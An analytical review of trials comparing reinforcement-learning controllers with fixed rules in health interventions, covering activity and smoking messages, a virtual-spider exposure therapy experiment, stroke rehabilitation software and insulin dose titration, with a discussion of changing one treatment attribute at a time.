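The fixed rule performed almost exactly like random choice. Its group walked 20 fewer steps a day than the random group in month 1 and 12 more in month 2 (p = 0.88). PEARL therefore shows that learning beat a weak rule for a month, but not how it would compare with a good one.

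Lee and colleagues used the feedback to identify one reason the rule failed. The rule sent more physical-opportunity messages than the other methods did, and users disliked that theme most. Some messages were written as if everyone had pavements or stairs nearby. A low physical-opportunity score may have meant that someone had nowhere convenient to walk, and the rule would then have sent them more suggestions they couldn't follow.

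Lee and colleagues conclude that a static rule may be insufficient when people's circumstances change from day to day. That is plausible, but a fixed rule can also respond to such changes, such as by dropping a theme after two thumbs-down ratings. PEARL's rule used only the survey from the first day, while the learned policy also used recent step counts, feedback and the day of the week, so the trial compared different information as well as different ways of choosing messages.

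PEARL also can't separate the effect of personalization from the effect of learning what works for people on average. The learned policy sent more afternoon messages and more messages about ability than random choice, and Lee and colleagues say it learned that later messages worked better across themes. If most of the benefit came from these average patterns, developers could get it with a one-line rule such as "send an ability message at 3 p.m." A fifth group following such a rule would have shown how much the daily personalization added.

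### Smoking trials with a proven rule

Two trials of messages for smokers used a stronger rule, which matched messages to how ready a person was to quit. In an earlier trial of 900 smokers, this rule had raised the odds of quitting by about 70% compared with a website without tailored messages.

*Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues, 2016) tested this rule against a learned system called PERSPeCT in 120 smokers. Both chose from the same 261 messages. PERSPeCT learned first from 846 current and former smokers' ratings of how strongly messages influenced them to quit, then from each participant's own ratings. It could choose only messages that suited the person's readiness to quit, a limit much like the rule it was tested against.

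Participants preferred the messages chosen by the learned system, PERSPeCT. The average rating reached 4 out of 5 on 23 of the 30 days with PERSPeCT and on 14 with the rule. The difference was clearest in the first 12 days and then narrowed. But among those who completed the follow-up, 36% of the PERSPeCT group and 32% of the rule group had stopped smoking for at least a day, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

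The larger trial, *Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention* (Faro, Chen and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 1,487 smokers to learned or rule-based selection of messages from a shared library and followed them for six months. Of those who answered the final survey, 35.4% in the learning group and 40.1% in the rule group said they hadn't smoked in the past week. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.08). Even the top of that range would mean an improvement of only about two percentage points over rule-based selection. Nearly half the participants didn't answer the survey, but the rates are still similar if they are all counted as smokers, at 19.7% in the learning group and 20.9% in the rule group.

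This is the best evidence here that learning adds little to a good rule, though it comes from one learned system. Faro and colleagues point out that their system had feedback from only about 900 earlier participants, far less than a large company would have. It also sent each person at most about 30 emails, so it had few chances to learn individual preferences.

The choice of reward may also have mattered. PERSPeCT was optimized for high ratings and got them, but a message that people rate as influential won't necessarily help them quit. PEARL's policy learned from steps, which were also the trial's outcome. That could be one reason it did better against its rule, along with the weakness of the rule.

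### DIAMANTE, REINFORCE and other trials without a rule

Supporters of learned messages often cite two smaller trials, DIAMANTE and REINFORCE. Neither had a group whose messages followed a clinician-written rule.

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) reports on DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The researchers planned for 276 participants, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment and they analysed 168. One group got daily messages chosen by Thompson sampling, another got daily messages chosen at random, and the third got only a weekly question about mood.

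According to the statistical model, daily steps rose by 606 over the trial in the learning group, 59 in the random group and 136 in the weekly group. Because the learning group started lowest, the effect may not be as much larger than PEARL's as it looks. The learning group's modelled average went from 3,197 steps to about 3,800, while the random group's went from 3,698 to about 3,760, so the two groups finished only about 50 steps apart. Some of the learning group's rise may have been a return to normal after an unusually low start.

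The learning group also got more messages. Each day the software could send one message with feedback on steps and one with encouragement, or skip either. Random choice skipped the feedback 20% of the time and the encouragement 24%, compared with 6% and 9% for the learned policy, which works out to about 18% more messages for the learning group. A rule that always sent both would have sent even more, and DIAMANTE can't show whether it would have worked as well.

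The REINFORCE trial tested text messages about taking diabetes medication, chosen by reinforcement learning. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, randomly assigned 60 people to receive these messages or none, and measured adherence with electronic pill bottles. The policy varied features such as positive or negative wording and whether the text mentioned loved ones. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). A plain daily reminder might also have helped, but the trial didn't test one, so it can't separate the effect of choosing messages well from the effect of sending any message.

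A larger trial that included random messages found no clear benefit from learning. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, analysed data from 1,121 adults in the 60-day StayWell program. All received daily questions about their mood. One group also received mental-health tips chosen by reinforcement learning, and another received tips chosen at random. Depression scores fell by 3.1 points with learning-chosen tips, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with mood questions alone, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers excluded 97 people in the learning group from the analysis because a coding error had kept them from getting the intended messages.

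StayWell's policy may have had too little data. It learned separately for each person and chose among 21 combinations of seven options (including no tip) and three times of day, so in 60 days it could try each combination fewer than three times on average. PEARL avoided this problem by pooling data across thousands of people.

Among the trials from 2025 and 2026 examined here, PEARL is the only one that compares learned messages with rule-chosen ones from the same library. Veeva's *adapt2quit an adaptive motivational system for socio economically disadvantaged smokers* lists a 757-person trial whose control group gets only texts encouraging quitline use. Tundra Space's *Piloting a Reinforcement Learning Tool for Individually Tailoring Just-in-time Adaptive Interventions* describes a 19-person weight-loss pilot and lists no comparison group. The review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions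 for physical activity* identifies the same gap for adaptive programs in general and calls for trials that compare them directly with static digital programs.

### Why a wrong message costs little

PEARL gives a rough estimate of how much harm badly chosen messages do. People who got random messages walked 78 more steps a day in month 1 and 63 more in month 2 than people who got none. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals make a drop of much more than 100 steps a day unlikely. Someone who gets an unhelpful message can dismiss it, and the software can send a different one the next day.

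*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that repeated messages can burden people or lead them to stop paying attention. In StayWell, people who got tips answered 74% to 76% of the mood questions, while people who got no tips answered 81%. Messages can also do harm in some settings, as the diet advice from the chatbot Tessa showed. PEARL reduced that risk because behavioural experts wrote or checked every message before the software could choose it.

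These conditions made it acceptable for PEARL to choose at least a fifth of its messages at random. A dosing controller can't experiment so freely. PEARL's policy was based only on steps in the next 24 hours. That window is reasonable for a walking prompt, but a dosing controller that used it could miss harm that builds up over several doses. Researchers testing doses also have to look for rare, severe events, which a small improvement in the average could hide.

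A fixed rule is also likely to be harder to beat in dosing than in health messaging. PEARL's rule did no better than random choice, whereas random insulin doses would be far worse than those from an ordinary pump. The learned controller's lead of 238 steps a day over PEARL's rule for a month is therefore little reason to expect a learned controller to beat an established dosing rule.

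## Experiments in exposure therapy and rehabilitation

Mistakes matter more in exposure therapy and rehabilitation than in walking messages, because the software determines how frightened a person gets or how hard a weak arm has to work. An unhelpful walking message wastes a few seconds. There is also less evidence about how therapy and rehabilitation software should make these choices. The most direct comparison between a learned controller and rules had 22 participants and used a virtual spider.

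### A spider that changes every 20 seconds

In exposure therapy, people with a phobia face what they fear in gradual steps until it frightens them less. Virtual reality gives a therapist precise control over the steps, but to treat a fear of spiders, someone still has to choose the right virtual spider for each patient. In *Spiders Based on Anxiety*, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2024) tried leaving that choice to software. The therapist would set a target anxiety level, and the software would adjust the spider until the patient reached it.

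The spider had six attributes:

| Attribute | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Standing | Walking | Jumping |
| Amount of movement | Slight | Moderate | Too much |
| Closeness | Far away | In the middle | Very close |
| Size | Small | Medium | Large |
| Hair | No | Yes | – |
| Colour | Grey | Red | Black |

Five attributes with three settings and one with two make 3⁵ × 2 = 486 possible spiders.

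The software estimated anxiety from skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Sensors on the left palm measured it, and the software converted the readings to a scale from 0 to 10. Zero was the person's lowest reading in a calm virtual landscape, and ten was 20 microsiemens, which the researchers assumed was everyone's maximum.

Each participant spent two minutes in the calm landscape and then 280 seconds with a spider that started at setting 0 on every attribute. The target was 3 out of 10 for the first 140 seconds and 7 for the rest, to imitate a therapist who raises the challenge. The software could change one attribute every 20 seconds. After another two minutes of calm, the participant met a second spider under the other controller. Half the group had the learned controller first, and the order made no significant difference.

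### How each controller picked the next spider

The rules came from an earlier system for fear of spiders, which another group published in 2021. They start from a correction factor:

$$c = \frac{\text{current anxiety} - \text{target}}{10}$$

Each attribute has its own thresholds for $c$. For example, the spider should jump if $c$ is below −0.7, walk if it is between −0.7 and 0.3, and stand still if it is above 0.3. The original system adjusted all the attributes together. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues had the software pick one at random from those the rules would change, partly for safety.

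The learned controller used Q-learning, with a stored value for each spider and each possible change to it. It usually made the change with the highest value and explored 5% of the time. The reward was a bell curve stretched to run from −1 to 1:

$$R = 2e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2} - 1$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the person's anxiety and the target, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as $d$ grows. The rewards in the paper's worked example fit a $\sigma$ of about 3.8.

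That example follows one run of each controller with a target of 7. The researchers based it on real logs but simplified it.

| Step | Change under the rules | Anxiety | Change under learning | Anxiety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Walking, slight movement, medium size, hairy | 4 | Walking, moderate movement, small, hairless | 4 | 0.47 |
| 1 | Movement becomes moderate | 5 | Movement becomes "too much" | 6 | 0.93 |
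| 2 | Spider jumps | 5 | Spider jumps | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | Movement becomes "too much" | 7 | – | – | – |

Both spiders stayed red and at a middle distance, and both ended up jumping and moving a lot. The rules needed one more step (20 seconds). According to the researchers, the learned controller used previous experience, while the rules relied partly on chance.

### What happened to 22 people

The two controllers did about equally well at the low target. At the high target, the learned one got much closer:

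| Measure | Learning | Rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in skin conductance, target 3 | 3.31 | 2.63 | Not significant |
| Squared error in skin conductance, target 7 | 6.82 | 22.34 | p < 0.01 |
| People whose skin conductance rose significantly | 22 | 16 | p < 0.01 |
| People whose self-reported distress rose significantly | 19 | 16 | Not significant |
| Average rise in self-reported distress (0–100) | 21.8 | 15.0 | Not significant |
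| Squared error in self-reported distress, high target | 891 | 1,538 | p < 0.01 |

Taking the square roots of the errors shows that, at the target of 7, skin conductance was typically off by 2.6 points with the learned controller and 4.7 with the rules, so people under the rules were still nearer to 3 than to 7. Average skin conductance didn't reach 7 with the learned controller either, though it rose from about 4 to 6 during the second half.

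Nineteen participants said the learned version was more stressful, two said the rule-based version was, and one saw no difference. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, participants averaged 57 with the learned version and 46 with the rule-based one.

In *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2025) conclude that learning did better on both physiological and self-reported measures. The physiological result is clear. The self-reports are mixed, since distress came closer to the high target with learning but didn't rise significantly more. The counts of people with significant results deserve little weight because they come from tests within each person's readings. Readings a second apart are nearly identical, so a small drift can easily appear statistically significant.

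### Problems with the comparison

Changing one attribute at a time put the rules at a disadvantage. Suppose a participant is at 3 when the target jumps to 7. The spider still has the settings the rules prescribe for someone on target: walking, moderately active and hairy, but far away, small and grey. The correction factor is now −0.4, so the rules prescribe setting 1 for every attribute. The original system had no rule for colour, but it would have made the spider bigger and more likely to approach at the same time. The modified version changes closeness, size and colour one by one, which takes three turns, or about a minute of the 140 seconds available. The learned controller also changed one attribute at a time, but unlike the original rules, it wasn't designed to change several at once.

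The published thresholds contain a bigger problem. Anxiety can't go below 0, so with the high target of 7 the correction factor can't go below −0.7. But the rules prescribe a jumping or very close spider only below −0.7, and a large or black one only below −0.8, so they can never produce any of these at that target. They also return to a small grey spider once anxiety reaches 6, before the person has reached the target. The worked example contradicts the printed thresholds, because its rules make the spider jump when anxiety is 5. If the software followed the printed thresholds, the learned controller could use every spider, while the rules couldn't use most of the frightening ones.

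A small change to the rules might have closed much of the gap. The researchers took the spider that gave each person their highest reading and sorted these spiders into eight groups. Nineteen of the 22 people were in groups whose typical spider jumped. A rule making the spider jump when the target went up would have suited most of them, although this result partly reflects which spiders each person saw.

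It is also unclear how much the learned controller learned. Its table covers 3,726 possible moves, counting every one-step change from each of the 486 spiders, and the controller can make at most 14 of them in a 280-second run. What it learns about a small grey spider jumping does not carry over to a large black one. Unless the table already held useful values from earlier training, most of the choices would have been close to arbitrary. The change of target made learning harder, because the values from the first half were for keeping someone at 3.

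Random changes to the spider could still have raised anxiety. The spider started at its mildest, so any first change made it more intense, and random changes would tend to move it towards the middle of the range. A third run with random spiders, like the random group in the Fitbit trial, would have tested this.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues argue that different people need different spiders, and report that participants reacted most strongly to spiders from their own group. Their grouping method guaranteed this result, because they placed each person in the group containing the spider that produced that person's highest reading. Participants' written answers about which features of insects scare them are better evidence of individual differences. Thirteen mentioned movement, eight mentioned size and five mentioned hairiness.

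### Raising anxiety without a therapist

The researchers weren't trained therapists, so they screened out anyone with a phobia to avoid harming them. Participants had only one session with each controller, and nobody measured whether their fear of spiders declined afterwards. The experiment therefore tested one step of the treatment but didn't show whether the treatment works.

There is already evidence that simpler programs work, and a learned controller would have to improve on their results. Most earlier virtual-reality treatments for fear of spiders took people through prepared scenes in order. In a 2002 trial that Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues cite, 83% of people who had virtual-reality exposure improved significantly, compared with nobody on the waiting list.

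Raising anxiety further can help when a therapist has chosen the target level. A spider that is too mild may not challenge the fear, and 15 of the 22 participants found the rule-based spider more pleasant. A therapist in the room can also see when to stop. Without a therapist, the ability to raise anxiety further becomes a hazard, for reasons beyond how well the controller learns.

The reward is the same for overshooting the target as for undershooting it by the same amount. With a target of 7, readings of 8 and 6 earn equal reward, although a frightened patient would be unlikely to find them equivalent. Skin conductance also rises with excitement and amusement, and 17 participants found the learned version more exciting.

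The anxiety scale could dangerously underestimate some people's anxiety. Suppose a person's skin conductance is 2 microsiemens when calm and never goes above 10, even in terror. The software would convert 10 microsiemens to an anxiety level of 4.4 and, because that is well below 7, keep adjusting the spider to make it more frightening. The system stops automatically at maximum anxiety, but this person's score would never get that high. Looking away from the spider could cause a similar error if it lowers the reading.

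These problems affect the rules too, but a controller that is better at raising anxiety can do more harm when a measurement is wrong. Participants could adjust a distress rating at any moment, but neither controller used it. A safety gate could block any increase once that rating passes a limit. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues say the system isn't ready for broad clinical use and plan to work with therapists before testing it on patients.

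### Stroke therapy in virtual reality

Rehabilitation has more trials with patients, but few address the choice between rules and learning. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* pooled 12 of its 25 studies and found that arm movement, scored from 0 to 66, improved by 7.47 points more with machine learning than in the control groups (95% confidence interval 5.38 to 9.57). The review puts the smallest improvement that matters to patients at 5.25 points.

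The review included studies that compared machine learning with conventional therapy, non-adaptive virtual reality, a sham treatment or no treatment. It excluded programs that adapted only by rules, and it lists no rule-based comparison group. So even if the figure of 7.47 were reliable, it couldn't show that learned adjustment is better than a threshold such as 80% correct.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Only eight of the 25 studies were randomized trials, and three of those had a low risk of bias. About two-thirds of the studies had fewer than 30 participants, and most weren't blinded. The review rates the certainty of the evidence on arm movement as moderate, but calls the findings proof of concept and advises against broad clinical recommendations.

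Some of the studies also don't match the review's descriptions. The review describes *Personalized rehabilitation approach for reaching movement using reinforcement learning* (Pelosi, Roth and colleagues, 2024) as a randomized trial with 24 patients and lists it among the 12 studies it pooled. But the paper reports a computer simulation of two invented patients, John and Mary, who pop virtual bubbles with a weak or painful arm, so there was no real arm movement to measure.

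The simulation still shows how the software learns. The software chooses each bubble's position from 256 options, and its reward favours positions the patient can reach only with difficulty. When John became able to reach a high corner, the number of bubbles there rose from 13 one day to 205 the next. Adapting this quickly required 400 bubbles a day. With 50 a day, John's abilities often changed again before the algorithm had adapted.

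Mary's case shows that the reward can favor painful reaches. On day 4 her shoulder got worse, and even the easy positions became painful. The formula gives about 0.87 for a slow, difficult reach and −0.3 for an easy one, so the software placed between 316 and 349 of each day's 400 bubbles where she could reach them only with pain. Pelosi and colleagues count this as successful adaptation, but a physiotherapist might have told her to rest.

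The review also counts a fixed rule as reinforcement learning. *Closed-Loop Task Difficulty Adaptation during Virtual Reality Reach-to-Grasp Training* (Grimm, Naros and Gharabaghi, 2016) tested the rule with five stroke patients, who moved a virtual ball to a basket while a mechanical frame supported the arm. After two successes, the software increased the distance by 7 cm. If a patient couldn't reach an object, the software moved it closer until they could, then used the shorter distance next time. Over 20 sessions, the average score for arm movement rose from 14.3 to 16.9. The study had no control group, so it can't provide a difference between treatment and control, yet the review names it among the pooled studies.

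A similar name may explain another error. *Counteracting learned non-use in chronic stroke patients with reinforcement-induced movement therapy* (Rubio Ballester, Maier and colleagues, 2016) tested whether patients use a weak arm more if its movements look larger and more accurate on screen. This amplification is the "reinforcement" in the title. All 18 patients had automatic difficulty adjustment and only half saw the amplified movements, so the trial tested the effect of what patients see, not how software should set difficulty. Both groups improved over six weeks, but only the group with amplification was still gaining at the 12-week follow-up.

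Some patients need easier exercises more than a better way of choosing exercises, because neither rules nor learning can select one that the program doesn't contain. *Domiciliary VR-Based Therapy for Functional Recovery and Cortical Reorganization* describes a home program that adjusted difficulty separately for each arm and kept average performance at around 70%. Small differences between the arms suggested that the easiest grasping tasks may have been too hard for people who couldn't close their hand fully.

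For cognitive training, the case for learned controllers is mostly theoretical. Stasolla and Di Gioia (2023), in *Combining reinforcement learning and virtual reality in mild neurocognitive impairment*, object that existing programs change the features of a task in a fixed order, regardless of which feature matters most to the individual. They also recognize that a controller that starts with random choices could frustrate people and put them off. They would therefore start with a policy suited to the type of exercise and then adapt it to the person. They acknowledge that there are no data on the combination they propose.

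### Sixteen correct decisions by HemiBot

HemiBot is a robot with a moving arm that stroke patients follow by pointing. It uses fixed rules, which are much easier for researchers to check. A camera takes about 30 readings a second. A reading counts as on target if the user's arm is within 10 degrees of the right direction and the wrist is within 50 cm of the end of the robot's arm. The score for a repetition is the percentage of readings on target. If the score is below 25%, the user fails the repetition and must do it again.

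Soldi and colleagues tested the rules for changing level on 16 healthy volunteers, who all began at the medium level. Eight did every repetition correctly, with an average score of 93.5, and the software moved them all up. The other eight followed a script of six attempts, in which they kept their hands in their laps for three attempts and followed only half the arc in another. Exactly half their attempts failed, which is the threshold for demotion, and the software moved them all down. A laboratory motion-capture system put all 120 repetitions in the same score bands as the robot's camera did.

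This is good evidence that the software works as specified, from the camera to the choice of level, since an error in tracking, scoring or adding up the results could have caused a wrong decision. The researchers could test this with healthy people because the rules determine the right choice beforehand. The spider experiment had no such list of correct choices, so its researchers had to judge the learned controller by its effect on people.

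The check provides little evidence about borderline performance. The scripted attempts were designed to score near 0, 50 or 100, well away from the cut-offs at 25 and 75. Real patients will often score close to the cut-offs, and the camera sometimes loses track of the wrist. Some volunteers who pointed correctly had session averages as low as 86. A patient who deserved 85 but lost the same 14 points would get 71 and stay at the same level. The therapist can correct a score, and Soldi and colleagues are considering a buffer around the cut-off to stop patients from moving back and forth between levels.

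The test also never triggered one of the three rules, which keeps the user at the same level when the session average is from 25 up to 75. The published rules also don't cover every session. Suppose a patient fails twice and then scores 30 on each of three accepted repetitions. Only 40% of the attempts failed, so the patient doesn't go down a level, but the session average of 18 is below the 25 needed to stay at the same level. The program may have a sensible default for such sessions, but the 16 correct decisions don't show whether it does.

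They also can't show that the levels help anyone recover. The cut-offs came from rehabilitation specialists and earlier research, and the team still has to test them on stroke patients. It also plans to replace the rules with a planning or machine-learning controller. Soldi and colleagues cite the stroke review's gain of 7.47 points to support real-time adaptation, but that figure doesn't come from comparisons with rules like HemiBot's.

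## Changing one treatment attribute at a time

A *single-attribute change* alters one property of a treatment, such as the dose of one drug, and leaves the rest unchanged. Clinicians often change treatments this way. In the virtual-spider experiment, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues also let the software change only one attribute at a time, partly to avoid harming participants and partly to measure the effect of each change.

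Changing one treatment attribute at a time keeps each step small, which should limit the harm from a mistake. If the patient gets worse, the clinician has one obvious change to suspect and can undo it by restoring one setting. However, this is slower than changing several attributes at once.

### Eleven possible spiders instead of 485

If each change moves one of the spider's six attributes by one level, at most 11 of the 486 possible spiders can follow the current one: two for each of the five attributes with three settings, and one for hair. Only six can follow the mildest spider, because each attribute is at its lowest setting and can only move up. Without this limit, any of the other 485 spiders can come next.

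Changing one attribute at a time makes even a learned controller partly predictable. A therapist may not know which change the software will choose, but can review all 11 candidates and object to any that seem too frightening. With ten attributes of three settings each, the therapist would check at most 20 candidates instead of 59,048.

Going from the mildest spider to the most extreme takes 11 changes, or 220 seconds at one change every 20 seconds. Each anxiety target in the experiment lasted only 140 seconds, which allows seven changes. Starting from the mildest spider, that is enough to reach 414 of the 486 spiders, but not the most extreme one. Someone who needs a scarier spider can wait another 80 seconds, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may not be able to wait while the software changes one setting at a time.

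Changing an attribute by one level can affect a patient's anxiety by different amounts. In the researchers' worked example, increasing one spider's movement by a single level raised anxiety from 4 to 6, while making the other spider jump had no effect. Designers need data or clinical judgement to choose levels that are small steps for the patient.

### One insulin dose and one rule

Basal insulin, a long-acting form that many people with type 2 diabetes inject once a day, is a common clinical example. Clinicians now often prescribe newer drugs that need little dose adjustment first, according to *The Modern Role of Basal Insulin in Advancing Therapy* (2025). In *Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), Marrison, Bragg and Tran prefer to start with basal insulin when people need insulin, and say the dose can change as often as every two or three days.

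*Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024), a chart based on US treatment standards, gives a rule short enough to memorize:

- Start at 10 units a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight.
- Add, for example, 2 units every three days until fasting glucose reaches the target.
- If glucose falls too low for no clear reason, cut the dose by 10% to 20%.

At higher doses, the rule's decreases are larger than its increases. For someone taking 30 units, the rule cuts the dose by 3 to 6 units after an unexplained low, which cancels one and a half to three increases.

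Two 24-week trials tested whether patients could apply such a rule themselves. *Take Control* (Russell‐Jones, Dauchy and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 631 people in ten European countries to adjust their own dose or have a physician do it. *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia* (Bonadonna, Giaccari and colleagues, 2020) reports ITAS, an Italian trial of 355 people who had never used insulin. Nurses supported the ITAS patients who adjusted their own dose.

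| | Take Control, patients | Take Control, physicians | ITAS, patients | ITAS, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 314 | 317 | 175 | 180 |
| Fall in glycated haemoglobin (percentage points) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| Dose changes per person | 9.7 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 9.3 |

The patients did at least as well as the physicians. Their advantage was barely significant in Take Control (0.13 points, 95% confidence interval 0.0004 to 0.26) and not significant in ITAS. Low glucose was about equally common in both groups. In Take Control, 36.2% of the patients who adjusted their own dose and 37.0% of the others had at least one episode. The corresponding figures for night-time episodes in ITAS were 3.4% and 4.4%. *Similar glycaemic control and risk of hypoglycaemia with patient- versus physician-managed titration* (Giaccari, Bonadonna and colleagues, 2021) found similar results across subgroups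 of the ITAS patients.

Patients may have had a small advantage in Take Control because they could change their dose every three or four days, while physicians changed it only at scheduled visits, which were monthly after week 12. The safety result may also depend on the drug, a newer and steadier form of insulin glargine. Sanofi makes the drug and employed some of the researchers in both trials. Russell‐Jones and colleagues cite two earlier trials, AT.LANTUS and ATLAS, in which people who adjusted their own dose of an older form had more episodes of low blood sugar with symptoms.

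The trials are good evidence that trained patients can follow a one-dose rule. They didn't compare it with a learned controller or with a rule that changes several drugs at once.

Small increases under this rule also add up. The American Diabetes Association (2024) lists a basal dose above 0.5 units per kilogram as a sign that someone may be taking too much. For a person weighing 80 kg, that level is 40 units. Starting at 10 units and adding 2 every three days, they reach it after 45 days. Because every increase is the same size, a limit on each step would not stop the software there. It also needs a limit on the total, as the insulin pump did when its gate allowed five reasonable doses in a row.

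### Two harmless changes that are harmful together

Two changes can each be safe alone and dangerous in combination. Suppose a person's anxiety $y$ depends on whether the spider jumps ($x_1 = 1$ if it does, 0 if not) and whether it is very close ($x_2 = 1$ or 0):

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$$

The last term is the *interaction*, the extra effect of the spider being both close and jumping. With invented values of $\beta_0 = 3$, $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_{12} = 3$, a distant jumping spider and a close spider that stays on the ground each produce an anxiety of 4. A close, jumping spider produces 8, but someone who had tested the two changes separately would have expected 5.

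Changing one attribute at a time doesn't prevent sharp increases in anxiety. Once the spider is jumping, bringing it closer changes only one attribute but raises anxiety by four points. The therapist would probably think closeness caused the increase, although closeness alone adds only one point. The limit still helps with recovery, because undoing the last change brings anxiety back to 4.

A safety gate could block the dangerous pair of settings if somebody knew about it. A committee could read through all 120 possible pairs for the six spider attributes, but it would need evidence about which ones to block.

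### Blaming the wrong change

A clinician can link a response to its cause only if the response arrives before the next change. After a pilot with three people, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues chose to leave 20 seconds between changes, as a compromise between keeping participants from getting bored and giving skin conductance time to react.

Suppose a larger spider raises a person's anxiety by one point in the first 20 seconds and another point in the next 20, while the spider's colour has no effect. If the software enlarges the spider and turns it black 20 seconds later, anxiety rises by one point after each change, so size and colour seem equally frightening.

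If the person is also getting used to the spider, and anxiety falls by one point every 20 seconds whatever the software does, both changes seem to do nothing. This problem is realistic, because Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues expect anxiety to decline over time when a program doesn't adapt. Keeping the spider unchanged for a few steps would help to measure the decline. Waiting a minute between changes would help with the delay, but a 280-second session would allow only four changes.

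Drugs that act at different speeds create the same problem. Doctors treat severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Jia, Burden and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020) that a common vasopressor has a half-life of seconds or minutes, while fluids have a half-life of hours. If a doctor gives fluids and adjusts the vasopressor an hour later, the next readings can reflect both changes, even though the doctor made them one at a time.

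In the insulin trials, patients and physicians dealt with delay by adjusting doses slowly. They based each change on the median of three consecutive daily readings, which also kept one odd reading from determining the dose.

### Why statisticians change several factors at once

In research, changing one factor at a time has a poor reputation. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) calls the practice "decisively wrong" and recommends varying all the factors together. The argument goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) recounts his view that experimenters usually had no grounds to assume that factors act independently.

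In a *factorial* experiment, researchers assign different people to different combinations of the factors. Suppose they have 120 people and two treatments, A and B. Testing one treatment at a time takes three groups of 40, with one group getting neither treatment, one getting only A and one getting only B. The researchers estimate each effect by comparing 40 people with 40 others. A factorial design adds a group that gets both treatments, making four groups of 30. The researchers can compare all 60 people who got A with the 60 who didn't, and use the same 120 people to test B. To match that precision, the one-at-a-time experiment would need 180 people, and none of them would get both treatments.

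The larger comparison gives A's *main effect*, the average of its effects with and without B. In the spider example, jumping adds one point when the spider is far away and four when it is close, so its main effect is 2.5, which is wrong in both situations. Researchers who suspect an interaction therefore have to look at the separate effects. These are less precise because each compares only 30 people with 30, which makes its standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the main effect.

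Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, which tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. The researchers assumed that the drugs didn't interact, so they could use every patient to study both. The drugs' effects on deaths did appear to be additive. Another experiment, ENACT, tested six changes to the feedback that hospital staff receive. Each change could be present or absent, which made 64 possible combinations. The researchers used 32, which saved effort but left them unable to separate some interactions from others.

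*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, is more favorable to the one-at-a-time approach. It describes the approach as a sensible start when there are many settings and little time, but warns that this method can't find an advantage that depends on a particular combination of two settings.

Fisher's case is convincing for learning about a treatment across many people, but not for treating one frightened patient. In a factorial trial, some participants would see a large, black, jumping spider straight away, which gradual exposure is meant to avoid. Developers could first test combinations of attributes on volunteers without a phobia, block the pairs that turn out to be unexpectedly frightening, and then change one attribute at a time with patients.

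### Treatments that have to change together

Sometimes adjusting one setting isn't enough to reach the treatment goal. At the end of Take Control, 72% of the patients who adjusted their own dose had fasting glucose in the target range, but only 30% had glycated haemoglobin below 7%. Russell‐Jones and colleagues suggest that many needed another treatment for the rise in glucose after meals, although a stricter fasting target might also have helped.

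Adding mealtime insulin can mean changing two doses. *ADA 2022 Intensifying Injectable Therapy* (2021) suggests starting with 4 units a day or 10% of the basal dose, and considering a basal cut of 4 units if glycated haemoglobin is below 8%. Starting with 4 units and cutting the basal dose by 4 keeps total insulin the same and changes only its timing. If software made these two changes at separate reviews, the patient would get 4 units a day too many or too few between them.

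Starting basal insulin can also require a second change. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, summarizes advice to reconsider sulfonylureas and meglitinides at that point, because these tablets can cause low glucose too. In ITAS, patients stopped taking them before their first insulin injection so that the researchers could attribute any low glucose to the insulin.

A rule can handle such cases by treating the linked changes as one action, such as "move four units from the basal dose to the largest meal". Whether this counts as a single-attribute change depends on how the designers describe the treatment. It changes two attributes if they are the basal dose and the mealtime dose, but only one if they are total insulin and the share taken at meals. Limiting changes to one attribute therefore protects patients only if the designers choose attributes that make medical sense.

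Emergencies leave less room for this kind of planning. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) describes a learned controller for sepsis that sets oxygen, vasopressors and fluids together. One performance measure is whether the controller increases treatment appropriately when a patient deteriorates. If it could change only one of the three at a time, a patient who needed more of all three would have to wait for two of them.

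### Limiting a learned controller's steps

Developers can impose a step limit on rules and learned controllers in the same way. Before each decision, a short piece of code lists the permitted next settings, and the controller must choose one. In the spider experiment, the learned controller compared the stored values of at most 11 changes, and it could not skip a level, whatever it learned.

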